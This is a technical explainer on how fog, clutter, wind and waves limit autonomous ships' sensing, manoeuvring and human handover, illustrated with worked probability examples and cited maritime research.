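Radar software usually deals with clutter by dividing the sea into small cells and comparing the echo from each with the average of its neighbours. It reports a contact if the echo exceeds some multiple of that average. The designer chooses the multiple by deciding how many false contacts are tolerable. In a textbook model where the echoes from the boat and the waves both fluctuate at random,

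chance of detection = (chance of a false alarm)^(1/(1 + S)),

where S is how many times stronger the boat's echo is, on average, than the clutter.

| Boat's echo compared with the waves | Detected, at 1 false alarm per 1,000 cells | Detected, at 1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times stronger | 53% | 28% |
| 5 times stronger | 32% | 10% |
| Equal | 3% | 0.1% |

If one sweep covers 100,000 cells, the looser setting produces about 100 false contacts per sweep, and the stricter one produces one every ten sweeps. But the stricter setting also loses nearly half the detections of the strongest boat in the table and more than two-thirds of the detections of the next strongest. If the waves double in strength, the detection rate falls at both settings.

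These figures are for a single look, and a real radar improves on them by combining several. But real clutter is also less regular than the modelled clutter. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025) describes it as spiky and changeable, and notes that a false echo that persists over several sweeps can start a false track, in which the software reports the course and speed of a vessel that doesn't exist.

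*Data-Driven Likelihood-Ratio Construction for Radar Detection via Bernstein Induction Operators* (2026) tested detectors on recorded sea clutter with artificial boat echoes added. When the echo was a quarter as strong as the clutter, the three best detectors found 18%, 17% and 13% of the targets.

Radar recordings of real small targets are scarce. *When marine radar target detection meets pretrained large language models* (2025) uses a popular dataset recorded on the east coast of Canada in November 1993. The researchers trained their detector on the first tenth of each recording and tested it on most of the rest, so the sea conditions were much the same in training and testing.

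Official radar requirements now cover rougher conditions. IMO's *Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (1981) required a radar to show a 10-metre vessel clearly at 3 nautical miles, but only in the absence of clutter. At a closing speed of 20 knots, that gives 9 minutes' warning. According to *IMO Performance Standard for RADAR*, an overview of the later rules, newer tests cover small targets in sea states 2 and 5 and in rain of 4 and 16 millimetres an hour. Sea state 5 covers waves only up to 4 metres, while the B ZERO project gave 6 metres as its safe limit.

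False detections matter as well as missed ones, because a ship may turn to avoid a wave and end up closer to a real vessel. The US Navy found that sensing problems on its unmanned ships depended heavily on the weather. Valenti (2024), in *Stormy seas*, reports that experts think software still struggles to tell whitecaps from obstacles.

### Ship motion and boats without AIS

Waves also move the sensors. With a camera 20 metres above the water, software can estimate a boat's distance from how far below the horizontal it appears. A boat 1,000 metres away appears 1.15° below. If the software misjudges the ship's own tilt by half a degree, it will estimate the distance as about 700 metres or about 1,800, depending on the direction of the error. On a clear day, the software can check the tilt against the horizon in the image. In fog it can't, so it has to rely on the ship's inertial sensors.

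Weather has little effect on AIS, but *A streamlined approach for intelligent ship object detection using EL-YOLO algorithm* points out that the receiving ship can't easily tell whether the information is genuine.

Small craft often lack AIS, and they are also the hardest to detect by radar and camera, even in fair weather. They take up few pixels in an image and are sometimes hidden in the troughs between waves. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* notes that radar may miss wooden boats. In *WaterScenes* (2023), a collection of 54,120 camera and radar frames from the water, the average kayak produced about seven radar points, compared with 81 for a ship, and reflected about a sixth as much radar power as the average buoy.

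### Why a second sensor helps less than expected

Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of objects in clear weather, which lasts 99% of the time, and 50% in fog, which makes up the other 1%. Each sensor's overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.49%.

If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same object 0.0149² of the time, or about 0.02%. But both get worse in the same fog. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the true figure is

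0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.26%.

The rate at which both sensors miss an object is about twelve times higher than the product of their average miss rates. Fog accounts for 96% of these joint misses, and in fog the pair misses one object in four. An engineer who tested each sensor separately and multiplied the two averages would see no sign of the error.

This is an example of common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. For two sensors with the same miss rate in each condition, the size of the effect has a simple form:

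joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across conditions.

In the example, the variance term is more than ten times the other term. Adding a third sensor of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate only to 0.125%, nearly 400 times the rate expected if the sensors missed independently.

Pairing a sensor with a worse one can reduce misses more than pairing it with a matched one, if the worse sensor fails at different times. Suppose one of the original sensors is paired with a radar that misses 5% of objects in all weather. The radar misses five times as many objects as the original sensor in clear conditions, but the pair misses only 0.07% of objects, less than a third of the figure for the two matched sensors.

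This is a good argument for putting radar alongside cameras in fog, which degrades both cameras and lidar. The argument is much weaker in rough water, where spray and motion degrade the camera and wave clutter degrades the radar. The ship in the opening example, rolling in fog among small boats without AIS, faces both problems at once.

### What detection tests have measured

Chen, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Object Detection in Maritime Navigation Scenarios Based on Vision–Radar Fusion*, tested a camera and a radar separately and together. They collected 3,848 images with matching radar frames from a small unmanned vessel and a Yangtze River ferry, covering the river at Wuhan, a lake and coastal waters at Weihai. As a rough check on whether the two sensors miss objects independently, the table adds a figure calculated by multiplying their separate miss rates.

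| Condition | Camera missed | Radar missed | Both would miss, if independent | Combined system missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 55.4% | 32.6% | 18.1% | 24.1% |
| Strong glare | 45.1% | 30.6% | 13.8% | 20.9% |
| Dense traffic | 40.2% | 23.1% | 9.3% | 17.2% |

The combined system beats either sensor alone everywhere, but it misses more boats than it would if the two sensors' misses were independent. One likely reason is that small, distant boats are hard for both sensors to detect. The comparison doesn't cleanly test independence, though, because the combined system can also reject a boat that one sensor found, in order to avoid a false contact. In fog, 58% of the camera's detections weren't ships, compared with about 26% for the combined system.

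The real miss rate in fog may be higher than the table shows. The researchers marked the boats in the images before looking up the matching radar data, so they probably never labelled boats completely hidden by fog, and those boats couldn't count as missed. They also divided the images at random, which may have put similar frames from one trip into both the training and test sets. They report identical precision figures for the validation and test images, so it is unclear which set produced them. They acknowledge that the data don't fully represent extreme conditions.

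*WaterScenes* evaluates detectors by average precision, a score that falls when they miss objects or report objects that aren't there. A camera detector, YOLOv8-M, scored 84.4 overall, 79.5 in bad weather and 74.8 in difficult lighting. Adding radar raised these scores to 88.8, 84.2 and 82.1. Radar reduced the gap between the overall score and the score in difficult lighting from 9.6 points to 6.7, but it reduced the gap for bad weather only from 4.9 points to 4.6.

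*RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors on K-Radar, a dataset of road drives in varied weather. Lidar did best in normal conditions, and its scores dropped drastically in fog, rain, sleet and snow, as physics predicts. But every system that used radar alone or radar with a camera scored better in bad weather than in good, which is puzzling because snow should not improve radar.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) investigated a similar oddity in lidar. They took five detectors trained in clear weather and tested them on 4,100 labelled frames from winters in northern Michigan. Scores rose as the snow got heavier. Filtering the falling snow out of the data raised scores by an average of 6.72%, but they still rose with heavier snow. The snowflakes were therefore making detection worse, but something else outweighed their effect. Cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more lidar points,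 which made them easier to find. Yang and Bos suggest that snow settling on the cars made them larger and less mirror-like, though they haven't yet confirmed this.

This result is a reason to be cautious about any score sorted by weather. A set of harbour images taken in fog might contain mostly nearby boats because the fog hid distant ones, so a detector could score well on it without being good at detecting boats in fog.

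### Why learned detectors fail in unfamiliar weather

Most modern detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Training adjusts the network until its outputs on those examples are good, but does not directly constrain its outputs on images unlike them.

Fog changes the pixel values that the network receives. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a dark boat might measure 0.2 and the sky behind it 0.8. At 500 metres in the 1-kilometre fog, only 22% of the boat's light gets through and airlight makes up the rest. The boat then appears at about 0.67, and the difference between boat and sky shrinks from 0.6 to 0.13. A network that learned to find hulls by their strong edges may miss the boat because its edges are now too faint.

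Adding a few foggy images to the training set may not stop a network from missing boats in fog, because training usually minimises the average error. If 1% of the boats are in foggy images and the network misses half of them, those misses add only half a percentage point to its overall miss rate. A small improvement on clear images can therefore reduce the average error more than a large improvement on foggy ones.

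*Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Wang and Leuven tested real-time boat detectors on images with 15 kinds of added distortion, including fog, noise and blur. They concluded that the detectors weren't robust. Water also produces patterns that a training set may not contain. In *LaRS* (2023), Žust, Perš and Kristan assembled more than 4,000 labelled scenes from lakes, rivers and seas to expose detectors to more variety. The best entries in a later competition on those scenes performed well at night, but according to *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023), tiny objects and unfamiliar reflections were still unsolved problems.

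### Remedies and their measured gains

Fog changes an image according to a known law, so engineers can add it to clear images. Liu and colleagues describe fading each pixel towards the colour of the fog according to its distance, then adding rain, snow or darkness. The method can produce as many training images as needed, with the boats already labelled, but it includes only the effects that somebody thought to model. Yang and Bos note that snow simulations usually model flakes in the air and leave out snow on the cars, which may be why they predict a steady decline that the real data didn't show.

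Real data from bad weather avoid that problem, but they are scarce and often mix several kinds of degradation. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 K-Radar sequences by camera visibility. The view was clear in 21 and partly blocked in 28, and nothing was visible in the other nine. The lidar and radar may also have been degraded in those nine. Liu and colleagues still list benchmarks for restricted visibility among the field's open problems.

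Better sensors seem to help more than better networks. In the fog tests by Chen and colleagues, an improved detection network raised the share of boats detected by 3.9 percentage points over the standard network, while adding radar to the camera raised it by 31 points. On the K-Radar dataset, *RADE-Net*, which uses only radar, beat an earlier radar detector by 5.4%, but it remained weak on pedestrians and bicycles, which return faint echoes.

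It is less clear how much of this applies to a cargo ship. *NavEYE* warns that car radar and marine radar work too differently for results to transfer easily. Chen and colleagues used a car-type millimetre-wave radar to track ships at about 1.5 kilometres, a distance covered in less than two and a half minutes at a closing speed of 20 knots. *Near-Range Environmental Perception for Inland Waterway Vessels* (2024) studies car radars that reach 200 metres, which is enough for close manoeuvring on a canal but not for avoiding collisions at sea.

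Another remedy is for the detector to report how uncertain it is. *RAF* gives more weight to whichever sensor currently seems more reliable, and a planner could slow the ship or keep a wider distance when uncertainty rises. This requires accurate confidence scores. About 40% of the contacts rated at 40% should be real, for example, but a network trained in clear weather may not be that accurate in fog. In one *WaterScenes* image with water on the lens, the detector found none of the sailors on a boat using the camera alone. With radar added, it found all but one, though with low confidence.

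A score attached to each contact also can't account for a boat that produced no contact, so the system needs to estimate how far away it can currently detect a small boat in each direction. AIS could help with this. If a ship 2 miles away broadcasts its position and the camera can't find it, visibility in that direction is probably poor, though this shows little about whether the radar would find a wooden boat. The planner would also have to use the estimate sensibly, and *ObsDriveBench* (2026) finds that researchers have barely explored how degraded and conflicting sensor data affect later decisions.

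## How wind and waves narrow the safe choices of a ship

If its sensors could detect every boat in the fog and accurately measure every wave, an autonomous ship would still weigh thousands of tonnes and have only its engines, rudder and thrusters to move it. Bad weather limits what these can do, and makes some courses and speeds dangerous even with no other vessel nearby.

### Wind and the limits of thrust

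Wind pushes on a ship with a force of about

F = ½ ρ C A V²,

where ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), C depends on the ship's shape, A is the area facing the wind and V is the wind speed. Since the speed is squared, doubling it quadruples the force.

This matters most in berthing, when a ship moves slowly sideways towards a quay. Consider a hypothetical cargo ship 150 metres long that stands 20 metres above the water, so that its side has an area of 3,000 square metres. If C is 1 and the thrusters can push sideways with 250 kilonewtons (about the weight of 25 tonnes), a wind blowing off the quay has these effects:

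| Wind speed | Force on the ship | Thrust to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 45 kN | 205 kN |
| 10 m/s | 180 kN | 70 kN |
| 12 m/s | 259 kN | None (9 kN short) |
| 20 m/s | 720 kN | None (470 kN short) |

The thrusters can hold the ship against a wind of up to 11.8 metres per second. If the wind averages 10 metres per second but gusts to 14, the force in a gust is 353 kilonewtons, which is more than the thrusters can counter, and the ship drifts even if the software has assessed the situation correctly. A gale starts at about 17 metres per second, so a ship could be within B ZERO's wind limit for the open sea and still be unable to dock without tugs. The ship's ODD needs a separate wind limit for berthing, preferably one that covers gusts.

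Low speed also weakens the rudder, because its force depends on the square of the speed of the water flowing past it. A ship that slows from 15 knots to 5 keeps roughly a ninth of its steering force, apart from what the propeller's wash adds, while the wind pushes as hard as before. Slowing down for fog in a strong wind therefore shortens a ship's stopping distance but makes the ship harder to steer.

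Software can help a ship hold its path against wind, waves and current, but it can't give the ship more thrust. *Embedded model predictive control for ship path tracking* describes a controller that does this by planning with a built-in model of how the ship responds to the forces acting on it.

### How heading and speed change the waves a ship meets

A ship heading into the waves meets them more often than one sailing away from them. The time between one crest and the next, as felt on board, is the encounter period (the encounter frequency is 1 divided by this). IMO's *Revised Guidance to the Master for Avoiding Dangerous Situations in Adverse Weather* (2007) gives a formula for it:

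T_E = 3T_W² / (3T_W + V cos α).

Here T_W is the period of the waves in seconds, V is the ship's speed in knots, and α is the angle between the ship's heading and the direction the waves come from, so at 0° the ship heads straight into them. In deep water, the waves travel at about 3T_W knots, so 3T_W + V cos α is the speed at which ship and waves approach each other.

A ship also has a natural roll period, the time it takes to roll from one side to the other and back when something tips it. Synchronous rolling occurs when waves arrive at the same interval, so that each one adds to the roll, like a well-timed push on a child's swing.

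Parametric rolling can happen even when the waves come from straight ahead. The hull loses some of its ability to right itself when a wave crest is amidships, and regains it when a trough is there. If this cycle repeats once or twice in each roll period, it can turn a very small roll into a violent one. The flared bows of modern ships make this worse because they plunge in and out of the water as the ship pitches.

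Suppose the hypothetical ship has a roll period of 15 seconds and is making 15 knots in 10-second waves.

| Waves from | Encounter period | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead (0°) | 6.7 s | Slamming |
| The bow (45°) | 7.4 s | Parametric rolling (about half the roll period) |
| The side (90°) | 10 s | Direct push on the side, but no match with the roll period |
| The stern quarter (135°) | 15.5 s | Synchronous and parametric rolling (about the roll period) |
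| Astern (180°) | 20 s | Several high waves in a row (twice the wave period), if waves exceed 6 m |

In slamming, the bow rises out of the water and crashes back down. Captains usually slow down to reduce it, but slowing this ship to 10 knots would lengthen its encounter period to 7.5 seconds, exactly half its roll period.

In waves from behind, a ship can also lose its steering. A steep wave may carry it along (surf-riding), and the ship may then swing suddenly sideways and heel over (broaching). According to the IMO guidance, the danger begins when the ship's speed exceeds 1.8√L / cos(180° − α) knots, where L is its length in metres and α is the wave angle, which is 180° for waves directly astern. At that angle, the threshold is 22 knots for a 150-metre ship but under 13 knots for a 50-metre one, so smaller vessels reach it at ordinary speeds.

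These dangers also depend on how the cargo is loaded. If a different load shortened the same ship's roll period to 10 seconds, waves from the side would match it exactly, and the stern quarter would no longer be the worst direction for rolling. Software that measured the waves perfectly but used an outdated roll period could steer the ship onto the most dangerous heading.

The guidance was written for people. It advises masters to time the waves with a stopwatch by watching a patch of foam, and to estimate the roll period in a calm sea. It also warns that its general rules may be too strict for some ships and too lenient for others. It does not cover slamming, collision or running aground. The master has to consider these separately, and anyone who turns the guidance into software has to add them.

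Even a correct wave forecast describes only typical waves. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency issued the notice *Navigation Safety* after a large wave fatally injured a container ship's officer. It says that about one wave in 2,000 is twice the significant height. With 10-second waves, that means one about every five and a half hours. In a day-long storm with a significant height of 4 metres, a ship should expect to meet at least one wave of more than 8 metres.

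### When avoiding a ship means turning into danger

In calm water with plenty of room, a planner can choose among many turns and speeds, and choosing the third best makes little difference. Suppose the hypothetical ship is heading straight into the waves at 15 knots when another vessel approaches from starboard, and the COLREGs require it to give way. A turn of 30° to 60° would cause resonance by bringing the ship's encounter period within 10% of half its roll period. A larger turn would put it nearly beam-on to the waves. Slowing to 10 knots on the same heading would cause the same resonance, and at 5 knots the ship would lose most of its steering.

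Parametric rolling takes several waves to build up, so a captain might accept a brief turn through the danger zone. If the planner rules out such a turn, only turns of up to about 15° remain. Moving 1 nautical mile to the side takes less than 5 minutes with a 60° turn, but more than 15 minutes with a 15° turn. The 1981 radar standard implied 9 minutes' warning of a small boat. That is enough time to move a mile to the side with the 60° turn, but the 15° turn would move the ship only about 0.6 nautical miles.

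Severe weather leaves a ship fewer safe actions and makes mistakes more dangerous. A late or clumsy turn that would usually delay a ship by a few minutes in a calm sea can shift its cargo or capsize it in high waves. Collisions are also harder to survive when lifeboats can't be launched safely. A planner can choose only actions that satisfy the weather limits, the thrust limits and the collision rules together, and there may be none even when each allows many.

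*A Ship Domain-Based Method of Determining Action Distances for Evasive Manoeuvres* (Szlapczynski, Krata and Szlapczynska, 2018) calculates how long a ship with the right to hold its course can wait before evading a vessel that fails to give way. The method first rules out every combination of course and speed that could cause stability problems in the current weather. It then simulates the remaining manoeuvres to find the last moment at which one of them would still keep the other vessel outside a safety zone. Because heavy weather leaves fewer manoeuvres, the ship may have to act earlier. *A Proactive Decision Support Method for Ship Collision Awareness Incorporating Ship Maneuvering* (2025) removes the repeated searching from this kind of calculation so that it can run in real time, but it still needs a realistic model of the ship.

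It is hard to get a model of how a ship moves in heavy weather. Szlapczynski and his co-authors explain that shipyards measure how a new ship turns and stops in calm water, and the turning circles posted on its bridge apply only to those conditions. They also consider ordinary training simulators inadequate, because the rolling on screen is mainly for visual effect. They used a more detailed model that simulates the ship's movement and rotation in three dimensions, but it still simplified how the ship slows down.

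### How MUNIN combined weather and traffic

MUNIN, an EU-funded research project, designed a bulk carrier that would cross the deep sea with nobody aboard. A crew would handle berthing, coastal waters and dense traffic, and staff on shore would monitor the rest of the voyage. *Interaction of Harsh Weather Operation and Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Navigation* (Burmeister, Bruhn and Walther, 2015) explains why the designers gave weather as much attention as traffic. Nearly half of all ship losses were founderings, a category that includes sinking in rough weather, and only 2% of founderings began with a collision.

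The design had two modules. The weather module used forecasts to route the ship around storms. If the ship met a storm anyway, the module estimated the waves from camera images and from the same radar echoes that hide small boats, and it measured the ship's motion with other sensors. It then chose a course and speed that avoided the conditions described in the IMO guidance. The collision module worked out which ship had to give way and planned a turn.

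Left to themselves, the modules could give opposite orders. The designers settled such conflicts with a set of priorities:

| | Normal weather | Harsh weather |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of collision | Follow the best route for the forecast | Limit the ship's motion |
| Risk of collision | Turn or slow as the COLREGs require | Do the same, but within the weather limits |
| Immediate danger | Make a last-second manoeuvre | Check the weather limits, but override them if nothing else works |

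In immediate danger, the system bypassed the ordinary autopilot and sent orders straight to the rudder and engine.

This ranking is sensible, since a collision seconds away is more urgent than a roll that might become dangerous. But in harsh weather the middle row allows fewer manoeuvres, so more encounters are likely to reach the bottom row, where the ship must turn hard in the waves that the limits were meant to protect it from. Fog would make this worse by shortening the warning.

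The project tested the weather module in a simulator on a figure-of-eight course, so that the ship met rough waves from many angles. On long stretches with waves from the side, slowing down wasn't enough to avoid the danger zones for parametric rolling. The ship drifted off its track until it reached the maximum permitted distance, then turned back across the waves. This behaviour would be harmless on the open ocean, but the ship may not have room for it near a coast or in traffic.

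The team prepared a collision-avoidance test from two months of recorded traffic between Barcelona and Mallorca, which included about 4,000 tracks and more than 100 encounters closer than 1 nautical mile. The recordings did not show how each hull responds to the sea, so this test used simplified ship models. Only the simulator could combine waves with traffic, and Burmeister and colleagues acknowledge that simulators only partly reproduce a ship's behaviour in harsh weather. They also found the IMO guidance so general that hazards might develop in conditions it treats as safe.

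### Wave limits inside the planner

MUNIN's priorities were fixed rules. Many newer controllers use model predictive control, in which the software simulates the next few seconds or minutes for many possible sets of orders, chooses the best, carries out the first step and then starts again. In a simplified form, it minimises

a × (distance off course)² + b × (rudder movement)² + c × (collision risk)

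added up over the period ahead, while keeping the predicted roll below a limit. The weights a, b and c express how much each of these matters.

A strict roll limit can leave the software with no solution, which is dangerous if a ship is about to hit something. The usual remedy is to let the ship exceed the limit but add a penalty, d × (excess roll)², to the total the planner minimizes. The value of d determines how much extra rolling the planner will accept to reduce the risk of collision. Few people outside the project would ever see this number, whereas MUNIN's designers set out their choice in a table that a captain can read and dispute.

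*Coordinated Energy-Trajectory Economic Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles under Disturbances* (2025) cites one controller that follows a path within roll constraints and another, from 2024, that reduces the roll of an uncrewed vessel in waves. Designers of larger ships can also use the second-generation stability criteria, which cover how a ship behaves in waves. The IMO approved interim guidelines for these criteria in 2020, according to DNV GL's *Technical Regulatory News No. 23.2020* (2020).

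Two planners from 2026 address running aground, rather than a different second hazard, alongside collision. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) plans routes that avoid both other ships and shallow water while following the collision rules. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) maps the risks of collision and grounding across an area and looks for a route around the high-risk parts. It simulated the research vessel Gunnerus entering Kristiansund, Norway, through a narrow passage at a constant 3 metres per second. A constant speed is reasonable for a harbour entrance, but in high waves, changing speed is one of the few useful adjustments a ship can make.

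Accounting for more hazards also takes more computing time, and the plan has to be ready before the situation changes. Each risk calculation in that planner takes about 0.19 milliseconds, but the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of points it considers, so doubling the points roughly quadruples the time.

A roll limit is meant to guard against peaks in roll, so it also depends on how accurately those peaks are predicted. *Reliability-aware short-term roll prediction for unmanned surface vehicles via multi-task learning* (2026) forecasts a vessel's roll from its recent rolling alone, without wind or wave data. According to the paper, the forecast may therefore miss sudden peaks when the sea changes quickly.

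### When machinery fails with nobody aboard

All these plans assume that the engine and rudder keep working, which is less likely in rough seas. A pitching ship can lift its propeller partly out of the water, so the load on the engine drops and then jumps when the blades re-enter the water. The motion also stirs up sediment in the fuel tanks, which can clog filters. If the engine stops, the ship can no longer control its heading and may drift side-on to the waves.

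On a crewed ship, an engineer can change a filter. According to TNO (2019), a Dutch research organisation, the engine crew maintains the mechanical and electrical systems and troubleshoots problems. With nobody aboard, shore staff might restart an engine remotely while the communications link is working, but they can't replace a part. Minor mechanical faults interrupted the Atlantic crossing of the Mayflower, an uncrewed research vessel. The thesis *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective* predicts that operation and maintenance will significantly affect whether such ships come into use.

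Ships usually guard against breakdowns with redundancy, which means carrying spare equipment that can take over. Suppose a ship has two generators and needs one, and each has a 1% chance of failing during a 400-hour voyage. If a crew can repair a generator in 10 hours, the ship loses all power only if the second fails during the repair, which happens on about 1 voyage in 200,000. Without repairs, the second generator has to last for the rest of the voyage, and the chance of losing both is twenty times higher, at 1 in 10,000.

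This still assumes that the generators fail independently. Engineers often allow for common-cause failures by assuming that some share β of all failures affects every unit at once. With a failure probability of p for each of two generators,

chance of losing both ≈ p² + βp.

If β is 5%, the second term is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the first. A third generator would reduce the independent part to 1 in a million but leave the common part unchanged. For example, sediment in a shared fuel tank can stop all three generators.

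Separate tanks, filters and engine rooms reduce β, as do different types of machine. But storms shake everything aboard at once, so a value of β based on calm voyages is probably too low for heavy weather. Few ships lose all power in storms, so there is little data for correcting that value.

### What seafarers expect and what automation does better

Ships' officers have raised many of the same concerns. In *How can maritime automation and autonomy be safely implemented?* (2026), Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology analysed written comments from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. They sorted the comments into twelve topics, including emergencies, backup systems and the ability to cope with different external conditions, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*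 (2026). One officer asked who would do the maintenance, and another asked how the ship would handle a total power failure.

Another wrote that in waves of more than 4 metres they wouldn't want to meet "an autonomous ship that doesn't use the 'bad weather route' like we do". A bad weather route is presumably a customary detour that gives more shelter or a better angle to the waves. If so, a planner that considers only its own ship would miss a problem. A powerful ship might handle the direct route safely, but it could then meet other vessels where their crews don't expect it, when they have little freedom to turn.

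This is one officer's comment, and the study doesn't measure how often such encounters would go wrong. The wider survey shows that officers distinguish between kinds of automation. Aalberg's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* reports that 2,016 bridge officers gave the automated systems already on their ships an average trust score of 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly 7,000 seafarers gave greater autonomy 2.19. Most of them had probably never sailed near an autonomous ship, so their score mainly reflects what they expect.

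Professional pride may also contribute to officers' mistrust of autonomy. Officers who were more committed to their work trusted autonomy less, and Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), suggests that some of the mistrust may come from a fear that seamanship will lose its place. Their concerns about waves could still be justified.

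But their comparison needs a realistic picture of crews. Officers work night watches, often with few colleagues, and a storm can keep them from sleeping for days. Burmeister and colleagues cite estimates that human error accounts for 65 to 95% of shipping accidents, and they name fatigue, which doesn't affect machines, as one cause of collisions. Such figures make crews look worse than they are, because nobody counts the accidents that crews prevent.

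In heavy weather, automatic controllers already adjust the stabiliser fins under a ship's hull, which tilt continuously to resist rolling. No person could make these adjustments for every wave. *Assessing Linear Control Strategies for Zero-Speed Fin Roll Damping* (2025) examines how to control the fins when a ship is barely moving. At that speed, the water flowing past gives them little lift, so they have to work mainly through drag. The controller is still limited by how far and how fast the fins can turn.

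Aalberg's team spent nine days on Norwegian car ferries that can automatically follow a set route and dock, but can't avoid other vessels. Officers valued the system in fog because it held the ferry's course, so both people on the bridge could give their full attention to looking out.

Some operators also used the emergency stop unofficially. If nobody took over near the dock, the ferry stopped and held its position, so in fog they deliberately ignored the alarm and used the pause to study their surroundings, although the written procedure required them to take control at any alarm. Aalberg leaves open whether this was skilled adaptation or a drift into unsafe habits.

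These ferries made crossings of 10 to 25 minutes, and the crews themselves reported the benefits. Their accounts support using automation to relieve officers in poor visibility, but they don't show that software can handle a ship in a storm better than a tired captain. Some ferry officers also worried that if they never docked by hand, they would lack the feel for it when the system failed.

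## What happens when the system reaches its limits

An autonomous ship will eventually meet fog too thick for its cameras or wind too strong for its thrusters. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships* defines the fallback as the measures that minimise risk when the system can't work properly, including when it has left its operational design domain (ODD). The obvious measure is to give control to a person. If nobody takes control in time, the ship has to reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can reach by itself.

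### From warning to control

Suppose a ship is steering itself with nobody on the bridge when fog closes in. For a handover to work, the software must detect that visibility has fallen below its limit and raise an alarm that someone notices. Before taking the controls and manoeuvring, that person has to work out where the ship is, what is around it and what the software was doing. Researchers call this gaining situation awareness.

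Each of the four steps in a handover depends on the one before it, so their chances of success multiply. If each works 95% of the time, the whole handover works 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. This assumes that the steps fail independently, but fog can affect several at once by obscuring the camera's view, shortening the warning and hiding the surroundings from the officer who arrives on the bridge.

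Time is the other constraint. Under the B ZERO limits, the alarm could come as late as 12 minutes before the closest approach. A captain who needs 3 minutes to take over has 9 left, which is enough for the hypothetical cargo ship to move a mile aside with a 60° turn, but not with the 15° turn that high waves might limit it to. A captain who needs 10 minutes has 2 left, which is too short for either turn. The grey fishing boat that appears at 600 metres in fog leaves 58 seconds for the whole response, so the handover has to start when the fog sets in, because waiting until the boat appears would be too late.

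### When the software does not notice

*Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020), a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, examined an imagined fleet of three uncrewed ships. One bridge operator and one engine operator supervised all three from land. Industry experts listed the hazards in a two-day workshop, and the report used their list to trace how a collision could happen.

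One of the main concerns is that the system can fail without raising an alarm. If the software fails to detect a boat, that boat won't trigger a call to the operator. The operator might still notice it, but only while monitoring the right ship, and largely by using the same sensor data that the software misinterpreted.

The same problem affects the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD doesn't list a case such as pair trawling, it sets no limit for the ship to cross, so every reading may look normal while the ship heads for the net.

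If the software detects a departure from the ODD with probability d, and the operator would notice a missed one with probability h, then

chance that nobody notices = (1 − d)(1 − h).

If the software detects 90% of departures from its intended operating conditions (d) and the operator catches 50% of those it misses (h), 5% go unnoticed. But if both depend on the same camera, the departures the software misses are also the ones the operator is least likely to see. If the operator catches only 10% of them, 9% go unnoticed, compared with 10% for the software alone.

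*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial remedy tested on a small vessel. A fast monitor flags camera images that differ from past experience. A vision-language model, which interprets both pictures and text, then chooses one of several short tracks that other software has checked for open water, or holds the vessel in place. A human can override it at any time. The system is meant for scenes that ordinary collision-avoidance software can't interpret, such as a flag warning of a diver below.

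On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered within 10 seconds nearly matched slower ones in scene understanding. When something was on fire, the chosen track kept the vessel farther from the fire than simple geometric rules did. A live harbour run also worked, from the alert to an operator taking over by joystick. But the evidence for the monitor that starts the process comes from a small sample, and a camera-only system is of little help in fog.

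### The DFFAS+ operating states

The Japanese DFFAS+ project avoids an abrupt handover of everything at once by dividing control into five states. The ship moves between them according to the sea area and conditions. The DFFAS+ Consortium's *DFFAS+ 概要説明* describes each state by what people must do. "Hands" means working the rudder and engines, "eyes" means gathering information, analysing it and planning, and "mind" means judging whether the software is working properly. *Assumptions Regarding the Envisioned MASS* (Kondo, 2026) adds the number of people on the bridge for ships of 700 gross tonnes or more.

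| State | Hands | Eyes | Mind | People on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Autonomous | Off | Off | Off | 0 |
| Monitoring Mind On | Off | Off | On | 1 |
| Monitoring with Approval | Off | On | On | 2 |
| Track Control | On or off | On | On | 2 |
| Manual | On | On | On | 2 |

In Monitoring with Approval, the software still plans manoeuvres, but a person must approve some of them. In Track Control, it only follows a set track, and people look out for traffic.

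When fog thickens over an hour, the ship can step down one state at a time, so officers are already on the bridge when they are needed. This is an advantage over a single switch between software and human control. But a sudden problem can make the ship skip steps. In the scenario in *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026), the ship drops straight to Track Control or lower if another vessel is less than 12 minutes from passing too close. Too close means within about 0.7 nautical miles ahead or 0.2 on the other sides, or within a set number of ship lengths.

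When the system reaches its limits, a ship in Full Autonomous mode would need two people to reach its empty bridge within minutes. Kondo assumes that two operators on land will navigate until they arrive. The DFFAS+ Consortium considers the time available to respond the biggest difference between ships and cars. A Level 4 car has to cope with its system alone, while a ship can also rely on its crew's procedures. This advantage holds on the open sea, where trouble usually develops slowly, but much less so among fishing boats in fog.

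### How long people take

Captains already face something like a handover when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 captains how long they need to get there and understand the situation, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. The average answer for an emergency was 2.9 minutes, and the longest was 10. Experience made no difference to their answers. For their most stressful call, they reported taking 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 available.

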